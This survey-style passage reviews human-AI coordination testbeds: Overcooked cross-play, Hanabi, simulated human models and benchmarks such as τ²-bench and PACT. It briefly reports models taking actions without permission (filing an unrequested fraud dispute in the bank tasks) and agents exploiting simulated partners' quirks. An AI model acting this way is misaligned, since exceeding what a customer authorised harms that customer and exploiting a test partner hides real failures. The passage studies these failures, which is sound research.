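The size of the gap also depends on the code used to train the agents, so the same layout can look trivial in one study and difficult in another. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary self-play in four of the same layouts. They found a gap of 246 in Coordination Ring, twice the earlier figure, and 66 in Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues had found almost none.

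Kang and colleagues' own method penalises the training partners for entering certain states, so they have to find other ways to do the job. An agent trained with these partners scored 316 in cross-play in Coordination Ring, with a gap of only 17, so the layout itself doesn't make a large gap unavoidable. The penalties mostly change the routes that partners take, which fits the state-coverage explanation. But they also expose the agent to different conventions, so we can't tell from this result whether state coverage or conventions matter more. In a study with 40 people, the method did best in all five layouts, although Kang and colleagues had tuned it separately for each environment.

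An agent can also have a small gap and still play badly. In Kang and colleagues' tests on Forced Coordination, a method that trains with a varied population had a gap of just 5, because it scored 38 with itself and 43 with others. Their own method had a gap of 33 but scored 160 in cross-play. Anyone choosing an assistant would prefer the second, so papers should always report the cross-play score beside the gap.

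A small gap also doesn't guarantee success with people. In Cramped Room, the human-aware agent of 2019 outscored the self-play agents when paired with real people. Gessler and colleagues played against the agents released from that experiment and saw them stall in the same layout when a person left plates on several counters. These were not the agents in the table, so this doesn't directly contradict the table's results. Still, two runs of the same algorithm may both lack experience with the same situations, and pairing them won't reveal failures in those situations.

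Poor state coverage may not be separate from poor cooperation. *PopGen* (2026) reports on self-play agents that had learned to plate and serve soup in Overcooked. When their partner followed a fixed script and also only plated and served, they never put an onion in a pot, so nobody made any soup. An agent trained with more varied partners added about five onions per episode. The self-play agents may have failed only because the situation was new to them, but taking over a job that a partner has left undone is much of what we want from an assistant.

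The 2025 experiment shows that a high score in Overcooked is weak evidence of an ability to read people. The game may still be useful for finding agents that can't be trusted with a new partner, and researchers continue to use it this way. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tests its agents in Overcooked with separately trained agents, a behaviour-cloned human model and real people.

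### A coordination problem that isn't one

Gessler and colleagues use a guessing game to show how a lack of state coverage can look like a failure to coordinate. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs, numbered from 0. Button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

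Alice and Bob don't need a code, although they seem to, because even-numbered bulbs always mean a cat and odd-numbered ones a dog, whichever button Alice presses. Agents trained in self-play nevertheless failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

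*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) includes a card game that, unlike the button game, poses a real coordination problem. Two players must privately choose the same card out of five, after seven rounds in which they can point at cards. One pair may have learned always to take the green card and another the purple. If a player from each pair meets, they can't work out which card to take from knowing the game, so they have to settle it by pointing. Self-play agents were perfect with their own partners and no better than chance with others. A bad cross-play result alone doesn't distinguish this game from the button game.

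### Why an open kitchen needs little interpretation

The original Overcooked starts every episode the same way, and each action has a predictable result. Two cooks who train together can therefore follow a fixed script without watching each other, as long as each knows the time and which cook it is. The script will fail with an unfamiliar partner, but both cooks can still see the whole kitchen, so neither has information that the other lacks. If the pot holds two onions, for example, both can see that it needs a third. According to Gessler and colleagues, capable agents will then fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately, such as stepping into the same space.

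This argument assumes that both cooks care only about the score. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, describe a kitchen where a valid soup contains three onions or three tomatoes, and the tomatoes are further away. They used fictitious co-play, which trains several pairs in self-play and then trains one agent with all of them, including their earlier, less skilled versions. Every partner had learned to cook only onion soup, so the final agent did too. When a person who disliked onions brought tomatoes, the agent, which had full information about the kitchen but not about the person's preferences, added onions and spoiled the soup.

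Yu and colleagues addressed this by training an agent with partners that have hidden rewards of their own, such as a bonus for handling tomatoes. People rated the resulting agent the most helpful. But it still maximises the game's points, and it accommodates a partner's preference for tomatoes because a spoiled soup earns nothing. In an assistance game, satisfying the person's preference would be part of the agent's goal.

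### Hidden recipes

In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' redesign of Overcooked, each cook sees only the area within a set distance. At the start of an episode, the game draws a recipe at random from a list, and it can draw another after each delivery. A sign shows the recipe, but it is visible only to cooks within that distance. The designer can also randomise where the cooks start and deduct 20 points for a wrong delivery.

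This brings the game much closer to an assistance game. The recipe serves as θ, which one cook knows and the other has to learn from the first cook's actions. However, the game has far fewer goals than MBAG. The kitchens adapted from the original layouts offer onions and broccoli, and each soup takes three items, so there are only four possible recipes.

Gessler and colleagues built three new kinds of layout, each in a simple and a harder version. In Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that reveals it to the other, for a small penalty. Agents that train together have an incentive to avoid the penalty by inventing a private signal, which a stranger won't understand. The Test-Time Protocol layouts have no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. Two strangers have to build a code by trial and error as they play, which no fixed policy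 can do reliably. In Demo Cook, the informed cook can only show the recipe by starting to cook, and the other has to notice which ingredients go in.

### Which methods fail

Self-play agents scored between 145 and 194 with their own partners in these layouts. The table shows what happened in cross-play.

| Layout | Self-play | Extra starting states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
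| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Two cooks who did nothing would score 0, and most of the results in the first four rows are no better than that. The self-play agents had learned signals such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. Other-play is designed to prevent such signals by shuffling the names of the ingredients separately for each agent during training, so that "onion on the counter" can't acquire a fixed meaning. This reduced the losses but rarely led to many correct soups. Fictitious co-play did best in the first four layouts, but it performed poorly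 even with a copy of itself, possibly because its pool of training partners was small.

Extra starting states no longer solve the problem, except in the simple Demo Cook layout, an exception Gessler and colleagues don't discuss. The extra states cut the gap there from 138 to 54, or by 61%, a larger share than in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. By the standard that disqualified the original game, this layout also partly tests state coverage.

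On the same layout, Benintendi and colleagues got a cross-play score of 117 with other-play, compared with the 47 in the table. They attribute the improvement to centring observations on each agent instead of using a fixed map, which had led agents to develop extra conventions tied to particular positions. Their new method, which also shows each agent where its partner's network is attending, scored 132. The new algorithm therefore added about 15 points here, and the change of format about 70. They tested the method only with AI agents, and a human cook wouldn't supply an attention map.

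*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the redesign had changed how agents behave. It measured whether one cook's observations and past actions help predict the other cook's next action, beyond what can be predicted from the other cook's own history. They did in one of five original layouts and nine of eleven in OvercookedV2, so hiding the recipe did make private information matter. But agents with memory did not score significantly better than agents without it in any layout of either game.

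This is a drawback in a test of assistance, because an assistant usually needs to know what the person has done so far. But the audit used agents trained together, which can leave a signal on a counter, where they can see it and don't have to remember it. A new partner who doesn't know the signal may still need memory.

### Agents that should adapt during play

If no fixed policy can succeed with every partner, an agent that learns while it plays is the obvious candidate. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested networks that take a record of their recent games as input and are supposed to improve without further training. The networks learned from recordings of games with 80 teammates, then played with new teammates that followed hand-written rules.

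In six familiar OvercookedV2 layouts, the two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, while a random agent got 7.4. Scores did not rise over 100 episodes with the same partner, and larger networks and longer records hardly helped. In the wide Test-Time Protocol layout, with the least capable partner, the two methods scored −18.0 and −23.4, while the random agent scored 0.

The failure to improve is clear, but the averages are less informative about how much help was possible. The most capable partner could deliver soups by itself, so even a random companion scored 35 to 40 points with it in four of the layouts. The trained agents scored exactly 0 with the two least capable partners in those layouts. A reference score from an agent trained specifically for each partner would show how much a good helper could have added.

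*DuoCook* (2026) tests language models in 20 kitchens inspired by Overcooked. Five models that can read images completed between 7.5% and 35% of the orders, and the two best did better than a scripted player. The game handles the walking and pauses while the model chooses what to do, so low-level control and reaction speed can't explain the low scores. But a single model controls both cooks, so it never has to interpret a partner. *DuoCook* therefore measures planning and the division of work. It does not measure how well a model would cook with a person.

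### Hanabi

Before OvercookedV2, most research on coordinating with strangers used the card game Hanabi. The players build fireworks by playing cards of each colour in order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to tell another player about the colour or rank of their cards. The team loses a life for each wrong play, and the maximum score is 25.

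Hanabi has the hidden information that the original Overcooked lacks, and agents trained on it develop private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would guess. But Hanabi provides only one complex setting, training takes a lot of compute, and agents' choices are hard to interpret. Gessler and colleagues warn that methods developed on one game may suit only that game, and they say the same caution applies to their own benchmark.

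Recent results give this warning some support. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) tests ordinary self-play with a higher entropy coefficient, which rewards an agent for varying its choices during training. In Hanabi, this brought cross-play scores almost up to self-play scores. With two players, it beat off-belief learning, a method designed for cross-play that needed over 240 hours of computing per run.

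Benintendi and colleagues then tried the same adjustment elsewhere. In the simple Demo Cook layout, the best setting scored 125 in cross-play, against 104 for ordinary self-play and 132 for their own method. In the card-matching game, none of the settings they tried did better than chance. Random variety in training can discourage an arbitrary code, but two agents that haven't trained together still need a way to agree on one of five equally good cards.

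## Simulated people who act in the world

Cross-play needs no people because all the agents share a goal. An assistant in MBAG, however, needs a partner with a house in mind, and real people can't supply enough practice. AssistanceZero trains for 8.2 million steps, equivalent to roughly 5,500 full-length episodes, or more than 1,800 hours of play at twenty minutes a house. Laidlaw and colleagues repeated this training with eight different partners. Most testbeds therefore use a human model for training, testing or both. A language model can simulate a person who only talks, but simulating one who moves around and places blocks usually requires another kind of model.

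### Planners that make mistakes

The simplest approach assumes that people do roughly what is best for their goal. A planner works out Q(s, a; θ), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The Boltzmann model then picks each action with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b; θ)).

The proposal for BASALT used the same formula for a simulated judge, with clips in place of actions. Suppose a simulated builder can place the right block (worth 1), wait (0) or place a wrong block (−1). With β = 1, it places the right block 67% of the time, waits 24% of the time and places a wrong block 9% of the time. With β = 3, it places the right block 95% of the time, and with β = 0 it chooses at random.

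The Boltzmann model needs no recordings of people, but it makes mistakes at random, and people mostly don't. Someone who always builds walls from left to right has a habit that an assistant could learn. If the order doesn't affect the reward, the model picks an order at random.

### Copies of recorded players

Behaviour cloning learns such habits from recordings. In MBAG, the recordings were 18 episodes from five people. Laidlaw and colleagues added variety by randomly swapping the block types during training, so that a stone house might become a wooden one. They also gave the network a memory, which improved its predictions. A network with memory can imitate a mixture of people because it can use earlier actions to predict later ones. For example, someone who starts slowly will probably stay slow.

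The weakness of cloning is that errors compound. The network has learned only from situations that the recorded people reached, and each uncharacteristic move leads to a situation less like those, where another is more likely. Even if the rate stayed at 1% per step, the network would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without such a move, and an MBAG episode can last 1,500.

Cloned players can also be weak because they don't look ahead. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a family of chess programs that copy players of different strengths. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to play below their level except in very fast games, which leave people little time to plan. The weakest versions seem to play better than the people they copy, because the mistakes of many players average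 out.

### Planning that stays close to the copy

Jacob and colleagues combined cloning with planning in a method called piKL. If τ is the cloned policy, the simulated person follows the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a)·Q(s, a) − λ·D_KL(π ‖ τ),

where D_KL measures how far π departs from τ and λ sets the penalty for departing. The solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

Suppose the clone of the builder above waits 60% of the time, places the right block 30% of the time and places a wrong one 10% of the time. With λ = 1, planning changes these figures to 41%, 56% and 3%, so the simulated builder still waits often but makes fewer mistakes. When λ is very large, the simulated builder acts almost exactly like the clone. If the clone gives every action the same probability, the formula becomes the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ.

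In chess and Go, a tree search does approximately the same thing, with a slightly different penalty. It raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. These gains are small, but some versions of the search beat the plain clone in more than 90% of games while predicting human moves better.

### Eight models of a person building a house

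Laidlaw and colleagues compared the three approaches in MBAG. They trained two reward-based models. One used PPO with a bonus for varied actions, which approximates the Boltzmann model, and the other used AlphaZero. They also trained three clones, one on episodes in which people built alone, one on episodes in which a person helped them, and one on both. They then built a piKL model from each clone.

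The comparison measures cross entropy and how much of a house the model builds alone in a given time. Cross entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with helper | Built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
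| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all episodes | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo episodes | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted episodes | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

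With natural logarithms, a cross entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 15%. The PPO model typically gave it about 1 in 200,000. The reward-based models also build far too fast, which leaves an assistant little time to help. The clones predict people well, but after ten minutes they have built at most about half as much as people do. The piKL model trained on all episodes comes close on both measures, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it for their main comparison of assistants.

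The match in speed is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose a setting that produced it. This setting plays the role of λ. The model built 39% of the house in three minutes at a lower value and 21% at a higher one. Five people are also too few to show how much builders differ.

The piKL model is noticeably worse at predicting people who have a helper (2.20) than people building alone (1.98), even though anyone working with an assistant has a helper. One likely reason is that its search assumes the other player will do nothing. A person simulated this way never leaves the roof for the assistant to finish or places a block just to show what the house should look like.

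Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it for 100 episodes with each of the others. In most pairings, the human model needed fewer actions and the pair completed at least as much of the house. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. This test is a better guide to choosing a human model than prediction accuracy, but it favours piKL somewhat. Six of the eight models come from the same 18 episodes, so an assistant trained with one of them was tested mostly with models from the same data. The later study with sixteen people included only one of the eight assistants, so nobody knows whether the ranking would hold with people.

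### Teachers who give wrong answers

Some simulated people judge what happens in the world but do not act in it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulates teachers who compare two clips of a robot. Earlier studies often used a perfect teacher, which always prefers the clip with more hidden reward. *B-Pref* adds five teachers that each depart from this rule in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
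|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | Picks by the Boltzmann formula, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |

To the Myopic teacher, something that happens ten steps before the end of a clip matters about a third as much as the ending.

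Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms that learn a reward from the teacher's answers, using two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO trains only on fresh experience, while PEBBLE also reuses old experience, which it relabels whenever the learned reward changes. Both often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, but PEBBLE stayed ahead in most environments. The faulty teachers therefore changed the scores more than the ranking, though the study compared only two algorithms.

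On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the algorithms learned more from the Equal and Skip teachers than from Oracle, the perfect teacher. A teacher that must choose between two nearly identical clips gives a correct answer, but one that probably exaggerates a trivial difference.

The Mistake teacher causes a different problem because both algorithms assume that teachers follow the Boltzmann formula, under which errors are rare when one clip is clearly better. If the clips differ by 5 points and β is 1, the formula gives a 0.7% chance of a wrong answer, but the Mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time, no matter how obvious the choice is. An algorithm that treats those errors as real preferences will distort the reward it learns to fit them.

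Researchers still use these teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates users with different tastes and uses B-Pref's noise to alter 16% or 28% of their answers. This is a reasonable test of whether an algorithm can cope with noise, but adding noise to a program doesn't make it resemble a person. Random errors tend to cancel out as answers accumulate, but if a teacher consistently likes something the hidden reward ignores, more answers only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong goal.

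### Partners with tastes of their own

The partners that Yu and colleagues built for Overcooked have consistent biases. Each partner's hidden reward is

R_w = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂),

where φ records events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and w is a list of random weights, one for each event. The partner learns to maximise R_w while a second agent maximises the game's own reward. The researchers discard partners that behave alike, add some ordinary ones and train the final agent with the whole group.

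They also proved that any fixed policy is the best response to some hidden reward, so in principle the method can produce any consistent habit. In practice it produces only biases about the events on the list. It also leaves out people who change their habits to suit the agent.

Yu and colleagues tested the agent with clones of recorded players, scripted partners that had strong preferences, and 60 people, about twelve in each kitchen. The table compares the agent with the best of three rival methods in each test.

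| Kitchen | Test partner | Agent trained with biased partners | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | Clone, agent in one starting position | 107.4 | 108.8 |
| Counter Circuit | Clone, agent in the other position | 106.6 | 111.1 |
| Counter Circuit | Script that puts onions on every counter | 107.5 | 88.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Script that only adds tomatoes | 277.9 | 23.3 |
| Distant Tomato | People who preferred onions | 340.3 | 343.7 |
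| Many Orders | Script that only adds tomatoes | 317.8 | 282.6 |
| Many Orders | People | 382.5 | 323.5 |

The choice of partner can change which training method does best. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, training with biased partners looked slightly worse than the best of three rival methods when the agents played with clones, but did significantly better than all three when they played with people. Yu and colleagues found that the clones' paths covered only a narrow part of what people do, so an agent could score well with clones without being ready for people who behave unusually.

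The scripts gave a better indication here, but they can also exaggerate a method's lead. The twelvefold lead in Distant Tomato came with a partner scripted never to touch an onion, and it disappeared with people who preferred onions. The researchers made sure no script matched a training partner, but they also chose which preferences to script, and their method is designed for strong preferences, so a designer with no stake in the result should write the scripts.

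### Learning the program instead of the person

An assistant that practises with one program for millions of steps may learn to exploit that program. Suppose a cloned cook freezes whenever there is a plate on a certain counter. An assistant that keeps the counter clear will get a higher score, which will look like good teamwork, but the trick is useless with a person. Testing with the same clone would hide the failure, as in the two-goal game.

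Simulated partners can still be useful despite this objection, since the MBAG assistant trained with a flawed model and still saved real people work. But a high score with a simulated partner needs to be checked in other ways.

One approach is to compare the human model with people before using it. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) used a game in which one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. Their simulated partners have human limits, such as slow reactions and trouble noticing small changes in speed. The researchers had 20 people fly alone and compared them with the simulated pilots on 22 features, such as how long they held down a key. They combined the features into one distance, which is 0 if two groups behave identically.

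The constrained pilots were at a distance of 4.12 from the people, compared with 7.41 for pilots without the limits. Simmons and colleagues also repeatedly split the people into two random halves, which were typically 1.19 apart. So the limits helped a lot, but the constrained pilots were still about 3.5 times as far from the people as the two halves were from each other. The limits made the match worse on five features, including the time spent doing nothing. The MBAG comparison has no such baseline. Its best clone has a cross entropy of 1.89, but we don't know what one person would score at predicting another.

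Another check is to test the assistant with human models it didn't train with. Simmons and colleagues built partners in four ways and tested every agent with all four kinds. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored 280.1 with new partners of the kind they had trained with and 232.6 with the other kinds. Agents trained with the constrained pilots scored 203.4 with new constrained pilots and 266.6 with the other kinds, mostly because constrained pilots are hard for any agent to fly with. The two types of agent did about equally well with partners unfamiliar to both.

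The held-out partners should differ in more than their random seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) proposes pairing agents from separate implementations of the same algorithm, after dropping any implementation that plays badly with itself. This could reveal agents that work together only because they share code.

A benchmark can also keep its human models secret. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) did this for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained models to imitate human players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human play. Entrants get 3,079 recorded games but not the models, which run on the organisers' server. Each team registers its experiment in advance and gets 1,000 games with the models.

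Keeping the models secret makes it hard to tune an agent to their quirks, but it doesn't make them behave more like people. Dizdarević and colleagues checked how well the models play with plain clones, how well they predict recorded moves, and whether they give and use hints as people do. None of these checks involves a live partner. All the recordings come from a website whose players follow a shared set of conventions, so a high score with the models may not carry over to play with someone who has just learned the rules.

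### Whether people would rank the algorithms the same way

A human model used to compare algorithms only has to produce the same ranking as tests with people would. This is a weaker requirement than copying a person perfectly, but checking it means testing the same algorithms with people.

The best recent evidence in favour of clones comes from Kang and colleagues, who compared seven methods. The method that did best with people in all five Overcooked kitchens also came first in all five with a clone of recorded players. This would be very unlikely if clones carried no information, so a clone can probably identify a clear winner. But the result doesn't show that the other six methods rank the same with clones as with people, and Yu and colleagues' result in Counter Circuit shows that tests with clones can miss a real difference.

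Simulated partners that rank methods as people do in one kitchen may not do so in another, because the ranking with people also varies between kitchens. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) reports a method that, with 20 participants, led in four kitchens but not in the hardest. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), a new method matched the earlier method GAMMA in Counter Circuit and did 38% better in a more complex kitchen. The paper suggests that both methods were near the maximum score in Counter Circuit. That is questionable, because Kang and colleagues' method later scored 168 there in cross-play, compared with 74 for GAMMA, although the maximum may be lower with human partners.

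Nobody appears to have measured how well a full ranking of agents in simulation matches one from people, and Simmons and colleagues say that such tests are rare. They plan one in which 100 people will each fly alone and with four types of agent, but they had not run it when their paper appeared in October 2026. The study may not show much about whether simulation ranks similar agents correctly, because three of the four types scored between 244 and 252 in simulation, and only the fourth, at 228, was clearly behind.

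## Testbeds for language-model assistants

When the human mostly talks, a language model can simulate them without recordings of people. The designer gives this simulated user a goal and a few facts, which it reveals gradually. The assistant, usually another language model, asks questions and calls tools, such as a function that looks up an order. Afterwards, a checker compares the outcome with what the goal required.

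These tests are cheap to run. In 2025, one attempt at each of the 279 tasks in τ²-bench cost about $40, including the cost of simulating the user. The benchmark comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The τ (tau) in its name stands for "tool-agent-user".

### A phone with two faults

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sets tasks in an online shop, an airline and a phone company. Customers of the shop and the airline can only talk to the assistant. Customers of the phone company also have a simulated phone with 30 functions, half for checking something and half for changing something. The assistant has 13 functions, mostly for customer records, but it can't see or operate the phone.

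In one task, a customer called John Smith reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The setup program has switched on airplane mode and loosened the SIM card, but the simulated user is not told this. The user's instructions contain a name, a phone number and the complaint, and they specify that the problem is fixed when the status bar shows a signal. They also call for mild frustration if the first fix fails.

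The assistant finds the account and asks whether airplane mode is on. The user checks the phone's status, which shows that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid, but reports only the first fault. The assistant has the user switch airplane mode off, hears that there is still no signal, and only then asks about the SIM card. Once the user takes the card out and puts it back, the phone has full signal.

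The user is this passive because standing rules require it to reveal information only when the assistant asks for it, never invent facts, use the phone only on request, and refuse to do several things at once.

Some users also have preferences that matter only if something goes wrong. An airline customer wants to bring a second passenger, but will travel alone if the total price exceeds $500. A shop customer wants to cancel an air purifier, or the whole order if that isn't possible, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. The assistant learns about each fallback only after reaching the obstacle that makes it relevant, so a single question at the start is unlikely to reveal all of θ.

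### What the checker looks at

John Smith's task checks only whether the phone has service at the end, so an assistant can pass even if it makes the customer try every setting in turn. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes two conditions for passing the shop and airline tasks. The company's database must end up in the right state, and the assistant must have told the customer everything essential, such as a flight time.

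Barres and colleagues built the phone tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with functions that cause it, repair it and test for the repair. A program combined faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The program also confirmed that every task is solvable and stays unsolved until all the repairs are done. The shop and airline tasks lack this safeguard. When company policy requires a refusal, an assistant that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state, so such an assistant would be a useful control for those tasks.

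Company policy also makes these tasks different from an assistance game, in which the human and the assistant share one reward. An assistant working for a shop, for example, may cancel an order only if the customer no longer needs it or ordered it by mistake. The score measures whether the assistant helped within the company's rules, so a customer could reasonably be unhappy with a conversation that passed.

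### Passing every time

A company that handles thousands of calls needs an assistant that succeeds every time, so τ²-bench repeats each task. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, defines pass^k as the probability that an assistant succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. Suppose one assistant always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both have a pass^1 of 50%, but the first has a pass^4 of 50% and the second only 6%.

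In 2025, GPT-4.1 had a pass^1 of 74% on the retail tasks, 56% on the airline tasks and 34% on the phone-company tasks. To find out why the phone tasks were harder, Barres and colleagues removed the user and let the assistant operate the phone itself. GPT-4.1 then scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher, so much of the difficulty lay in getting the user to do the work. This is a useful control for any assistance testbed, because it separates knowing what to do from being able to help someone do it.

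Frontier models now routinely pass over 80% of the tasks in all three settings. In March 2026, Sierra released a harder setting, a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the average task needs 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. GPT-5.2 initially scored 25.5% on pass^1 and 9.3% on pass^4. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^4 would have been about 0.4%, so it must have solved some tasks fairly reliably and others almost never. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, uses a different set-up, and the highest score on its *τ³-Banking* page is 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max.

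The bank tests an assistant's reading better than its understanding of customers. Even when Sierra gave the assistant the right documents, the best pass^1 was only about 40%, so finding them was only part of the problem. But the bank does test for one common failure of assistance, in which some models did what the customer needed and then added extras without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. The checker penalises these extras because they change the database.

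### When a robot should ask

τ²-bench does not penalize an assistant for asking another question. By contrast, *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a household robot that has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption.

The robot shares a virtual house with one of ten simulated people, each with a personality, daily routines and a memory of earlier days. At each of 12 hourly steps, it sees the beginning of what the person is doing and has to infer their broader intention and what help they need. It can ask a limited number of questions about either before acting. Some runs keep the same person for five days. Others rotate among three people, so what the robot learned about one person may not apply to the next.

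He and colleagues score the result with a measure they call clarification utility,

U = C / (T + K),

where C is the number of steps with correct help, T the number of steps and K the number of questions. Suppose a robot asks nothing and gets 6 of 12 steps right, so U is 0.5. If three questions raise that to 9 correct steps, U rises to 9/15, or 0.6. But a robot that asks once at every step and gets all 12 right scores 12/24, the same as the silent robot that was wrong half the time.

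Under this formula, one more question raises U only if it adds more than U correct steps. A question must therefore add more correct steps to raise a good robot's score than a bad one's, even though it interrupts the person just as much. A fixed penalty per question, like the one Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used, avoids this problem.

Robots that could ask questions generally did better than robots that had to guess. The difference was clearest in the harder of two kinds of task, where the robot got only a video and no verbal description. Asking more often did not reliably help. The model that asked most often had been prompted with two examples of when to ask, but two trained policies were nearly as accurate with fewer questions. The trained policies often asked more at first and less later, as one would hope of a robot learning a person's preferences.

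The size of the benefit is harder to trust, because whenever the robot in *PACT* asks what the person intends, the simulator replaces the robot's guess with the true intention. Real people misunderstand questions, answer vaguely and change their minds, and some get annoyed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when robots should ask than about how much they would gain by asking.

### Agreeing on what to call things

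A person and an assistant who work together also need words that both understand. Psychologists call this shared understanding common ground and have studied it for decades by having one person describe a pattern that another has to build. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) turns one of these experiments into a test for AI.

A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and has to build the pattern by following the Helper's typed messages. The pair solves a practice puzzle and then four more that reuse the same pieces in new arrangements, so a good name for a piece should save effort later. In half the pairs, the Helper can also see the Worker's progress. The AI plays either role. When it is the Worker, it faces the same problem as an assistant, because only the human knows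 the goal.

Forty people played with GPT-4.1, ten in each combination of role and view. Like pairs of people, these pairs built the pattern correctly more often when the Helper could see the work. Human Helpers who could see the work also used fewer words as the puzzles went on.

Unlike the human pairs in earlier studies, these pairs did not become more accurate with practice. People normally talk more when they can't see each other's work, but these pairs did not, and they asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer repairs. Judging by the logs, GPT-4.1 was often the cause. When a person building without a shared view asked if a move was right, the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. Another person had to tell it to rotate a piece, and repeat the instruction when the piece came up again in the next puzzle.

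Poelitz and colleagues did not have pairs of people play their version of the game, so some of the differences may come from typing instead of speaking. They also tested only one model, which was already old when they published. Still, a test of this kind can reveal a failure that final scores would not show, such as an assistant that accepts a vague description and guesses.

### Partners with personalities

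*CollabBench* (2026) varies the simulated partner's personality, using profiles based on the Big Five, a standard set of traits. One anxious partner, for example, hesitates and sends many messages. The two games are Overcooked and a household task in which the players find items and carry them to the right place.

To build the profiles, the researchers had several language models play with assigned personalities, grouped similar stretches of play, and summarised each group as a description of how such a player thinks and acts. They discarded profiles that a model couldn't follow consistently. Partners with personalities made the games harder. The household task took 9.3% more steps, and Overcooked scores were 23.1% lower.

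The table gives results for assistants in the first of the two player positions. A language model grades helpfulness by deducting points for faults.

| Assistant | Household task, steps (fewer is better) | Overcooked score | Helpfulness, household task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.5 | 135.2 | 2.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.3 | 136.5 | 2.32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.7 | 135.5 | 2.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 | 86.9 | 1.22 |
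| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 71.6 | 99.2 | 1.43 |

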